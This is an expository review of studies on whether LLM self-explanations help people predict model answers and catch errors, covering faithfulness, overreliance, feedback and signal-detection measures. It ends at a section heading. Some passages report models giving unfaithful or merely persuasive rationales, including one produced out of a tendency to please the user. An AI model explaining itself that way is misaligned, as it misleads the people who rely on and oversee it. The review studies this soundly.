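Unlike a heatmap, a language model can state its criterion in words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In the first phase, 28 volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, either a reasoning trace or a justification written afterwards.

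Each of the 50 original questions had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of them freely, and the other four came from specific kinds of edit.

| Follow-up question | Example of the change | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Different key term | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
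| Added context | the animal is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Reversed assumption | France has a president, not a king | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| All | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two percentage points is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance or to seeing the same question a second time. People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve predictions, but their results for human participants are much stronger evidence that explanations increased confidence.

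How much an explanation helps depends on the follow-up question. When GPT-4's answer stays the same, an explanation adds little, because many people guess that anyway. If an edit reverses a condition that the explanation never mentioned, the explanation gives people no basis for predicting the new answer. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up. One participant read that school lunch programmes serve eligible students, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed a lunch. But a persuasive detail could also mislead. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly assumed that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

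The form of the explanation also matters. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared feature attributions put into words with explanations that models wrote themselves. Three small open models answered questions about a passage of text, and GPT-5 mini, standing in for a person, predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The table gives the average gain over predictions made without an explanation.

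| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.6 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 2.1 |
| The most influential word or phrase alone | −0.3 |

A single word gave the predictor too little context. The reworded attributions read better than the plain template sentences but helped much less, so fluency did not make up for weaker evidence. Reasoning traces had the largest effect here, although the study with human participants had found no clear advantage for them when language models did the predicting. The tasks may explain the difference, since a trace that works through a passage often brings up facts relevant to other questions about it, while a trace about Aristotle and laptops helps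 little with any other question.

### How an unfaithful explanation can still help

Mayne and colleagues found that language models' explanations of their own answers make the models easier to predict, though there are good reasons to doubt that these explanations are accurate. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may produce a coherent rationale out of bias or a tendency to please the user, and that both its answers and its explanations can change from one run to the next. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that faithfulness varied greatly with the model and the task.

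Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as the share of a predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a predictor that improves from 70 to 79 per cent accuracy has removed 9 of its 30 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. The models' explanations gave gains of 11 to 37 per cent. Hong and Roth's human participants gained about 5 per cent on the same scale, though on different questions.

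They treat this gain as a measure of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related cases. But most of the gain has another source, since it remained when they replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. Across the five families they compared, the borrowed explanations produced between 88 and 95 per cent of the original gain.

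The unrelated model had no access to the process it was explaining. Its explanation still helped because capable models know many of the same things and weigh them in similar ways. If one model writes that chest pain during exercise points to heart disease, readers can use that to predict fairly well how another model will assess the next patient. Hong and Roth found the same with reasoning traces. A trace from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by 18.2. The additional improvement from a model's own explanations is better evidence of self-knowledge than the total improvement. It is small but consistent, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in Mayne's five model families.

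A false explanation can also lead to correct predictions when it partly overlaps with the true one. In the bank's false letter, the reason given for the refusal was that the sum was too high for the applicant's income. A reader who believes this will predict that the same applicant would be refused on an income of 20,000 and approved on 50,000. Both predictions are right, because the formula gives scores of 2 and 8. The letter is right that more income helps but wrong about the sum, so the reader would wrongly expect approval if the applicant halved the request and kept the same income. An unfaithful explanation can thus do well on a prediction test if the test cases happen to vary in the right ways, and still be useless to somebody who acts on the reason it gives.

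### Language models in place of people

Studies with thousands of predictions often use language models instead of people, who are slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined what such studies measure. In it, language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that sorts biographies by profession. The classifier was right in half of the test cases and wrong in the other half, so a predictor that ignored it and always gave the true profession would score 50 per cent.

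On several datasets, the language models scored above 70 per cent when given only the task and the category names, without examples or explanations. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both. Explanations then added little. In a test with the categories dentist, physician and surgeon, one explanation method described the dentist category with terms like "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs against it. The language models averaged 71.2 per cent with either method. Poché and colleagues suspect that the models mostly solved the classification task themselves and made little use of the explanations.

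Hiding the category names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", fails as a remedy when an explanation reveals what the labels stand for. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation that revealed only that Class_0 had to do with surgeons, and it beat every real method. Once a language model knows what the labels stand for, it can go back to solving the task itself without learning anything about the classifier.

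They used language models without reasoning, of up to 15 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026. A stronger model might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at solving the task without them. In Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4, the stronger of two language-model judges gained about 15 points from explanations and the weaker one about 31, while the human participants gained 2. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the judges worked on a larger set of questions and models. But where people and a judge predicted the same cases, they agreed only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Relying on the judges would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

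### Predicting a machine and noticing its mistakes

People who learn to predict a machine from an explanation may still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found this in a series of experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted features. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

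For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight weights did worst, so seeing the weights did not help by itself.

The last two apartments were odd, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the weights corrected these prices less than people who couldn't. A visible formula is as faithful as an explanation can be, and those who saw the short version had already shown that they could predict its output. But they missed that the formula could not handle the apartment in front of them.

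Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the disadvantage of visible weights to information overload, and a later experiment supports this explanation. When they added a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout, the disadvantage nearly disappeared. In another experiment, people estimated each price themselves before they saw the model. Those with visible weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier rounds, probably because estimating the price first had made them look at the apartment.

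## Whether explanations help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones

People who decide with a machine's help can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. An explanation might make one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common, so researchers count them separately. Agreement is the share of the machine's right answers that a person accepts. Overreliance is the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts, and error recovery is the share that the person corrects.

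When there are only two possible answers, such as approving or denying a loan, anyone who rejects the wrong one has also found the right one. With more answers, a person can reject the machine's mistake and then make a different one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with help from a machine that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Its explanations are so clear that both can always tell whether it is right. They therefore reject every wrong answer, but must then classify the image themselves, which Avery does correctly 80 per cent of the time and Blake only 50 per cent.

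The accuracy of a person and a machine together follows from these rates:

accuracy = machine accuracy × agreement + machine error rate × recovery

This is true by definition, because in each case the machine is either right or wrong, and the person has to accept its answer or replace it. The formula gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent for Avery and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent for Blake. Both pairs achieve human-AI synergy, meaning that each pair does better than either the person or the machine alone. Augmentation is easier to achieve, because the pair only has to do better than the person alone.

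A high rate of overreliance doesn't always mean that people chose badly. Suppose a machine recommends lending to two applicants with identical files, and one repays while the other defaults. Judged by results, a loan officer who followed both recommendations relied on the machine properly once and overrelied on it once, though the files gave no reason to treat the applicants differently. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the machine was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person knew. This standard is fairer to the officer but harder to measure, and the experiments below mostly judge reliance by results.

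### A logic test

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The questions test logical reasoning and need no legal knowledge. The researchers chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 answered correctly and four that it answered wrongly, and they showed its answers to all the students. One group of 20 saw only the answers. The other three groups also saw, respectively, the model's stated probability for each option, an explanation by a human expert, and an explanation by ChatGPT-5.

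| What students saw | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

For the last group, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 72.5 per cent. For the students who saw only the answer, it gives 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 48.5 per cent, below the 60 per cent they would have scored by always accepting the machine's answer. ChatGPT-5's explanations therefore added 24 points, 16 from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones.

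The improvement in recovery is the more interesting result, because an explanation that merely made people more trusting would have lowered it. But it is based on few decisions. Each group had twenty students who saw four wrong answers each, making 80 decisions per group. The group with ChatGPT-5's explanations got 38 right, and the group with the answer alone got 22. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic, 22.30, for the differences in recovery and in accuracy. One is presumably a copying error, so the statistical support for the difference in recovery is unclear.

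The experiment also does not establish synergy, because no group worked without the machine. Students who scored 48.5 per cent when shown the machine's answer are unlikely to have scored more than 72.5 per cent without it, but only a group working alone could confirm this.

### Visual puzzles

The same researchers also used puzzles in which the solver chooses which of eight panels completes a grid of patterns. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the machine's answer, then an explanation. They could change their answer at each step. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap for a specialised neural network called DCNet.

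| | Alone | After the machine's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the machine's answer improved people's accuracy, with little change in their confidence. Adding the explanation made them slightly more confident but no more accurate.

Cohen and colleagues also found no sign that the explanations had helped students when the machine was wrong and hurt them when it was right. In the cases analysed, students' accuracy stayed at about 34 per cent after the explanation when the machine was wrong, and fell from 65 to 62 per cent when it was right. But with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

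People's confidence before they saw the machine's answer made more difference. Students who disagreed with the machine switched to its answer 82 per cent of the time if their initial confidence was at the lowest level, and 36 per cent if it was at the highest. Sticking with confident answers protects people from the machine's errors only if their confidence is a good guide to whether they are right.

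Another experiment with these puzzles put 100 students into five groups of 20. The machine was right 60 per cent of the time. Students working alone scored 24.6 per cent, and the four groups with help scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no reliable differences among them. Students with text explanations accepted 84.2 per cent of the right answers and recovered from 16.2 per cent of the errors. Those who saw DCNet's probabilities accepted 75.8 per cent of the right answers and recovered from 37.5 per cent of the errors. Despite these very different rates, the formula gives the two groups similar accuracy, 57.0 and 60.5 per cent. The difference in recovery across the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and these two groups had different machines and different puzzles, so it isn't certain that the form of help was responsible.

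The researchers then calculated that the students would have scored 69.5 per cent if DCNet's answer had replaced theirs whenever its top probability was more than ten points above the next one. They didn't test this simple rule on new participants, but the result suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that students weren't fully using.

### If the machine were right 95 per cent of the time

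A machine that is wrong on four questions in ten gives people many errors to correct. Suppose ChatGPT-5 had been right on 95 per cent of the law-school questions, and students with its explanations had kept the same rates of agreement and recovery. They would have scored

0.95 × 0.892 + 0.05 × 0.475 = 87.1 per cent

This is far above the 60.8 per cent that the rates for the answer alone would give, so the explanations would still help the students. But it is about eight points below the machine's own accuracy, because the students would correct nearly half of its few errors but reject more than a tenth of its many right answers.

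In general, the pair beats the machine only if the corrected errors outnumber the rejected right answers:

machine error rate × recovery > machine accuracy × (1 − agreement)

With the rates from the logic test, this holds only when the machine's accuracy is below about 81 per cent. If the machine were 95 per cent accurate and people recovered from its wrong answers at the same rate, they would have to accept at least 97.5 per cent of its right answers to match its accuracy.

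These calculations assume that the rates stay constant as the machine improves, which they probably wouldn't. People who see that a machine is nearly always right are likely to accept more of its answers. The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. If agreement rose to 99 per cent and recovery fell to 25 per cent, the pair would score 95.3 per cent and just beat the machine. When a machine is very accurate, then, a good explanation may help mostly by dissuading people from overruling its right answers.

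### Averages over many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To compare results across tasks, researchers divide each difference between group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. An effect of 0.5 means one group's average score was half a standard deviation higher than the other's.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles. People given a machine's answer and an explanation did better than people working alone by 0.59 standard deviations. They did better than people given the answer without an explanation by 0.07 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

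Haag repeated the comparison in 2026 with 27 articles and got nearly the same result. People given a machine's answers with explanations did better than people given no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people given the answers alone by only 0.09. In one experiment on classifying beer reviews, individual scores had a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would have raised accuracy there by less than half a percentage point.

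Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear assignment to groups or selective reporting.

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | not clearly reported |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The most careful studies give no good evidence that explanations help on average, and they make a large average benefit unlikely. The kind of explanation didn't account for the differences between studies. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these figures are too uncertain to rank the three.

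Explanations can change people's behaviour even when their average effect is near zero. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) show how such an average can arise in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They thought earlier studies had given explanations little chance to produce synergy, because the machine was usually much better than the people, so they chose cases on which the two were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered law-school questions. Some saw the machine's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

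On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent and the machine alone scored 84. People who saw the machine's answer and confidence scored 89, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted scored 88. Across all the tasks, every group with the machine's help scored higher than either people or the machine alone, but adding explanations never reliably improved on showing just the machine's answer and confidence.

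Explanations of the machine's chosen answer made people more accurate when that answer was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the law-school questions, but not on the book reviews. The two effects largely cancelled out. If a machine is right 84 per cent of the time, accepting its right answers two points more often adds 1.7 points to total accuracy, and correcting its wrong answers ten points less often takes away 1.6. Total accuracy hardly changes, even though the person has become much worse at catching errors.

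Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also explaining the second most likely answer when the machine's confidence was low. People became less likely to follow its low-confidence recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve. When they doubted an answer, they still had to find a better one. They also had to catch errors the machine made with high confidence, for which the system gave no argument against its own answer.

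### Synergy and feedback

Comparing people who have the machine's help with people who don't matters where the law or professional responsibility requires a person to make the decision. An organisation that is free to let the machine decide alone also needs to know whether adding a person improves the decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference.

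Whether people or the machine did better alone mattered much more. The pair beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the machine by 0.54 where the machine was better. In one experimental design used for several tasks, the machine was right about photographs of birds 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, the machine again scored 73 per cent, but people managed only 55 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

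The same pattern has continued with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers, had covered 420 papers by October 2026. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Systems that gave explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. This result favours explanations more than the 2024 one, but it comes from an exploratory comparison between studies that also differed in other ways, and it concerns gains over people alone, not over the better of the person or the AI.

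Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments didn't give people a fair chance to learn when to trust the machine. They checked whether participants in the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis had received outcome feedback, which means being shown the right answer after deciding. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition with such feedback.

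| Conditions with explanations | Results | Average synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When people saw no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when feedback lets people learn to check how reliable the machine is. This is plausible, because a person who sees a highlight on the wrong part of a picture, rejects the answer and then finds out that the answer was wrong learns that such a highlight can signal an error. Without feedback, the same person could form the opposite belief and never find out that it was mistaken.

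Feedback may not have caused the difference, however. None of the studies assigned only some of their participants to get feedback, so the comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks, machines and participants. The results with both explanations and feedback come from only five papers, and the interval for their average includes zero.

The experiments by Bansal and colleagues are among them, and they had other features that favour synergy. The researchers matched the machine's accuracy to people's, and they paid people judging reviews a bonus for exceeding 90 per cent accuracy, which nobody could reach by copying a machine that was right 84 per cent of the time. Everyone also got feedback. People who saw only the machine's confidence did just as well as those given explanations, so the explanations weren't what made the feedback valuable, at least in these experiments.

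Berger and colleagues checked whether other features of the studies could explain the pattern. When they adjusted for the factors from the 2024 meta-analysis, such as whether the person or the machine did better alone, the direction of the result didn't change. This strengthens their case, but with so few studies the adjustment can't separate features that tend to occur together, and it can't account for anything that nobody recorded. A much better test would use one task and one machine, and randomly assign people to get explanations, feedback, both or neither.

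Feedback is also hard to get in many real decisions. A bank learns only after months or years whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help less when it is late or unreliable.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh effort against what they gain from being right, usually without being aware of it. They can accept the machine's answer with almost no effort, check it, or do the task alone. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had no reason to use it.

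They tested this account with mazes, in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four exits, and participants had to find the only one they could reach from the start. A simulated machine suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a path to that exit. When the machine was wrong, the path went through a wall, so the explanation always contained evidence of the error.

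Highlighting the path reduced overreliance and raised people's accuracy in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares to a side, but it did not clearly reduce overreliance in small and medium ones. When the researchers instead gave the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. The list contained the same information as the highlighted path, but readers had to trace every step in the maze themselves.

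When the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall, making the error impossible to overlook, overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, so the exact figure means little, but the result shows that people don't simply accept whatever a machine tells them. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

In these experiments, explanations reduced overreliance during the test, even though participants had received feedback only in training. This is some evidence against the view that explanations need feedback to be useful, but the training may have been enough to teach participants what a wrong path looked like.

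### Explanations that settle the answer

Fok and Weld make the stricter claim that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the maze to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A highlighted path is the solution itself, so someone who follows it to the exit without meeting a wall knows the answer is right and doesn't have to trust the machine.

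Most explanations in the research literature are not like this. A feature attribution may show that a machine rated a film review as positive because of the phrase "special effects wowed me". The phrase is positive, but the review may end by calling the film terrible, so the highlight shows what influenced the machine but not whether its answer is right. The same kind of highlight works well for a factual question. If the machine answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a reliable encyclopedia that says so, the reader can accept the answer without checking further.

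Even in the maze, an explanation can confirm a correct answer but can't prove an answer wrong. A path that goes through a wall shows that the explanation is faulty, but the suggested exit might still be reachable by another route. If it isn't, the person still has to find the right exit. This is why an explanation can reduce overreliance without improving error recovery by the same amount.

To support their claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the machine's answer. In all five cases where they judged that it did, the person and machine together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when shown only the machine's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld made these judgements themselves when the results were already public, so the split would be more convincing if people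 who didn't know the results had done the sorting.

### Both accounts, tried on the logic test and the puzzles

The logic test is a problem for that classification. Fok and Weld classed the expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used for law-school questions as not allowing verification. Cohen and colleagues reused those explanations, which again helped little. But agreement and recovery were far higher with ChatGPT-5's explanations for the same kind of question. Whether people can verify an answer must therefore depend on what the explanation contains, not on the task alone.

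One possible reason is that Cohen and colleagues had asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on how every answer option related to the argument. Fok and Weld make a similar conjecture about a different maze, where the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route. They think showing the route to one exit wouldn't help much, because the routes to the other two might be shorter, but showing the shortest route to each exit would. Answering a law-school question also means choosing the best of several options, so comments on all of them make comparison easier. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, wrote the expert explanations for wrong options as arguments in favour of those options, so a reader who saw one got a case for a wrong answer instead of help in judging it.

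The effort of checking explains less here, because the expert explanations were at most two sentences long and quick to read. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, only 2 per cent of the participants whose comments they analysed on this task said that they had used the explanations to check the machine. Short explanations were evidently not enough. Readers also had to be able to tell from them whether the answer was right, which could still require most of the reasoning needed to answer the question.

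In the visual puzzles, by contrast, an explanation such as "each row has one more triangle than the row above" is easy to verify in principle, since the solver can count the triangles. Yet recovery in the group given text explanations was only 16.2 per cent, so being verifiable in principle isn't enough to help people catch errors. The effort of checking explains the result better. The solver has to turn each sentence back into shapes and positions and compare these with the grid, much like someone following written directions through a maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest the same cause, but add that the two tasks also differed in the machine and in the quality of the explanations, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered. For some puzzles, the researchers had to tell Claude how many shapes there were because it miscounted them.

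The two accounts differ less than they first appear to, because Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree and that an explanation can help by making it easier. To help, an explanation must contain evidence about whether the answer is right, and people must be able to check that evidence with less effort than solving the problem would take. ChatGPT-5's comments on the law-school questions may have met both conditions, while the expert explanations perhaps met only the second and the puzzle texts perhaps only the first.

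This account fits the results, but it is an after-the-fact interpretation, and with two adjustable conditions it could fit many other results too. A proper test would measure beforehand how much effort checking takes, for example by timing people as they judge whether an explanation is sound, and then predict where recovery will rise. Vasconcelos and colleagues took a step in this direction by measuring how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. Consistent with the account, people valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow. The effort will also vary from person to person, since a physician or an experienced inspector can check at a glance what a student has to work out, and some people mind the effort less.

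Neither account requires the explanation to be faithful. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision faithfulness hardly matters, as long as the person can use the explanation to check the answer. For example, a path drawn through a maze is just as useful for checking if the machine guessed the exit and found the path afterwards. The students who caught ChatGPT-5's errors may likewise have learned something about the argument in the question but nothing about why the machine got it wrong. If so, they would be no better prepared for a wrong answer that came without an explanation.

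## When an explanation persuades instead of informing

An explanation is informative if it makes a person better at telling a machine's right answers from its wrong ones. It is merely persuasive if it makes the person accept more of both. Suppose a loan officer reviews 200 recommendations, half of them wrong, and accepts 60 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, so that 60 per cent of the officer's decisions are correct. With persuasive explanations, the officer might accept 77 right recommendations and 60 wrong ones, which would lower accuracy to 58.5 per cent. With informative explanations, the officer might accept 70 right ones and 30 wrong ones, which would raise accuracy to 70 per cent.

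Accuracy favours the informative explanation here only because the machine is wrong so often. If 95 per cent of its recommendations were right, and the officer accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, accuracy would rise from 60 to 75 per cent with the persuasive explanation and to 70 per cent with the informative one. Assessing how well someone tells right recommendations from wrong ones therefore requires a measure other than accuracy.

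### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory provides such a measure. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence for it exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from real signals and from noise, measured in units of the evidence's spread. Bias, also called the criterion, is where the observer sets the threshold.

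When a person judges a machine's answers, a hit is accepting a right answer and a false alarm is accepting a wrong one. So the hit rate is the same as agreement, and the false-alarm rate the same as overreliance.

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A sensitivity of 0 means the person accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. A negative bias means the person leans towards accepting.

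The loan officer starts with a sensitivity of 0.51 and a bias of 0. The persuasive explanation barely changes sensitivity, to 0.49, but moves the bias to −0.50. The informative explanation roughly doubles sensitivity, to 1.05, and leaves the bias at 0.

Many explanations will both inform and persuade to some degree, so a rise in overreliance doesn't show that an explanation was uninformative. If acceptance rose from 60 to 90 per cent for right answers and from 40 to 45 per cent for wrong ones, overreliance would increase, but sensitivity would also rise, to 1.41.

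### Five ways to present an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to leave people with little to go on but the explanation. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

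The study compared five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answer, and another also saw its full reasoning trace. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial systems display. The fourth saw an argument for the answer written by a second model, and the fifth saw that model's arguments both for and against it. The table gives the acceptance rates implied by Palod and colleagues' pooled results, with sensitivity and bias calculated from them.

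| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2, and people told the two apart at least as well (measured by sensitivity) with traces as with two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues also write that only two-sided arguments led people both to accept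 more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summaries did so too, by a smaller margin.

People who saw a trace became more willing to accept any answer, while people who saw two-sided arguments were about as willing as those who saw no explanation. With half the answers wrong, the trace and two-sided groups were equally accurate, at 60.4 per cent.

Further tests in the paper, which allow for differences between participants and between problems, support the same conclusion. The odds of a correct judgement were almost the same with a trace as with two-sided arguments (1.01 times as high). Compared with two-sided arguments, seeing only the answer gave 0.72 times the odds of a correct judgement, and seeing a one-sided argument gave 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer. These last two results were the only statistically significant ones among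 twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance. In simpler comparisons of the same groups, the margins of error for both differences include zero.

The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Each group made about 200 judgements. Even if these were all independent, the 95 per cent interval around each sensitivity would extend almost 0.4 in either direction, and the advantage of traces over the bare answer could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9. Confirming an advantage of the size observed would take roughly 100 people per group. The experiment gives some reason to think that several kinds of explanation help people discriminate a little, but no reason to rank two-sided arguments above traces in this respect.

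Before seeing each answer, participants had said whether they could solve the problem. Their accuracy varied with what they said.

| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
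| Arguments on both sides | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Having no explanation worked best for people who thought they knew the answer and worst for everyone else. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for people who are unsure. The results support this for people who might have solved the problem with more time, but those who could not solve it did slightly better with the trace than with two-sided arguments. The figures for people who thought they knew the answer probably rest on very few judgements, since 61.5 per cent could be 8 out of 13 or 16 out of 26.

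Arguments for and against an answer can help a reader judge it even if the model that wrote them had not been told whether the answer was right. In one problem, the machine correctly gave the value of an integral as π²/4 − 2. The argument for this answer worked through the calculation. The argument against it listed mistakes someone might make, such as a sign error that would turn −2 into +2, but identified none in the actual working. A careful reader could take the weak objections as a sign that the answer was right, but this would fail whenever the model could write an equally good argument for a wrong answer.

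Participants also rated whether the reasoning helped them understand how the machine reached its answer. They rated one-sided arguments helpful 83 per cent of the time and traces 57 per cent, although the arguments came from a different model. When people called a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when they called it unhelpful. They had also judged the answer correctly less often, 56 per cent of the time compared with 67 per cent. The rating came after the judgement, so people may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

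### Finding the fault in a chain of reasoning

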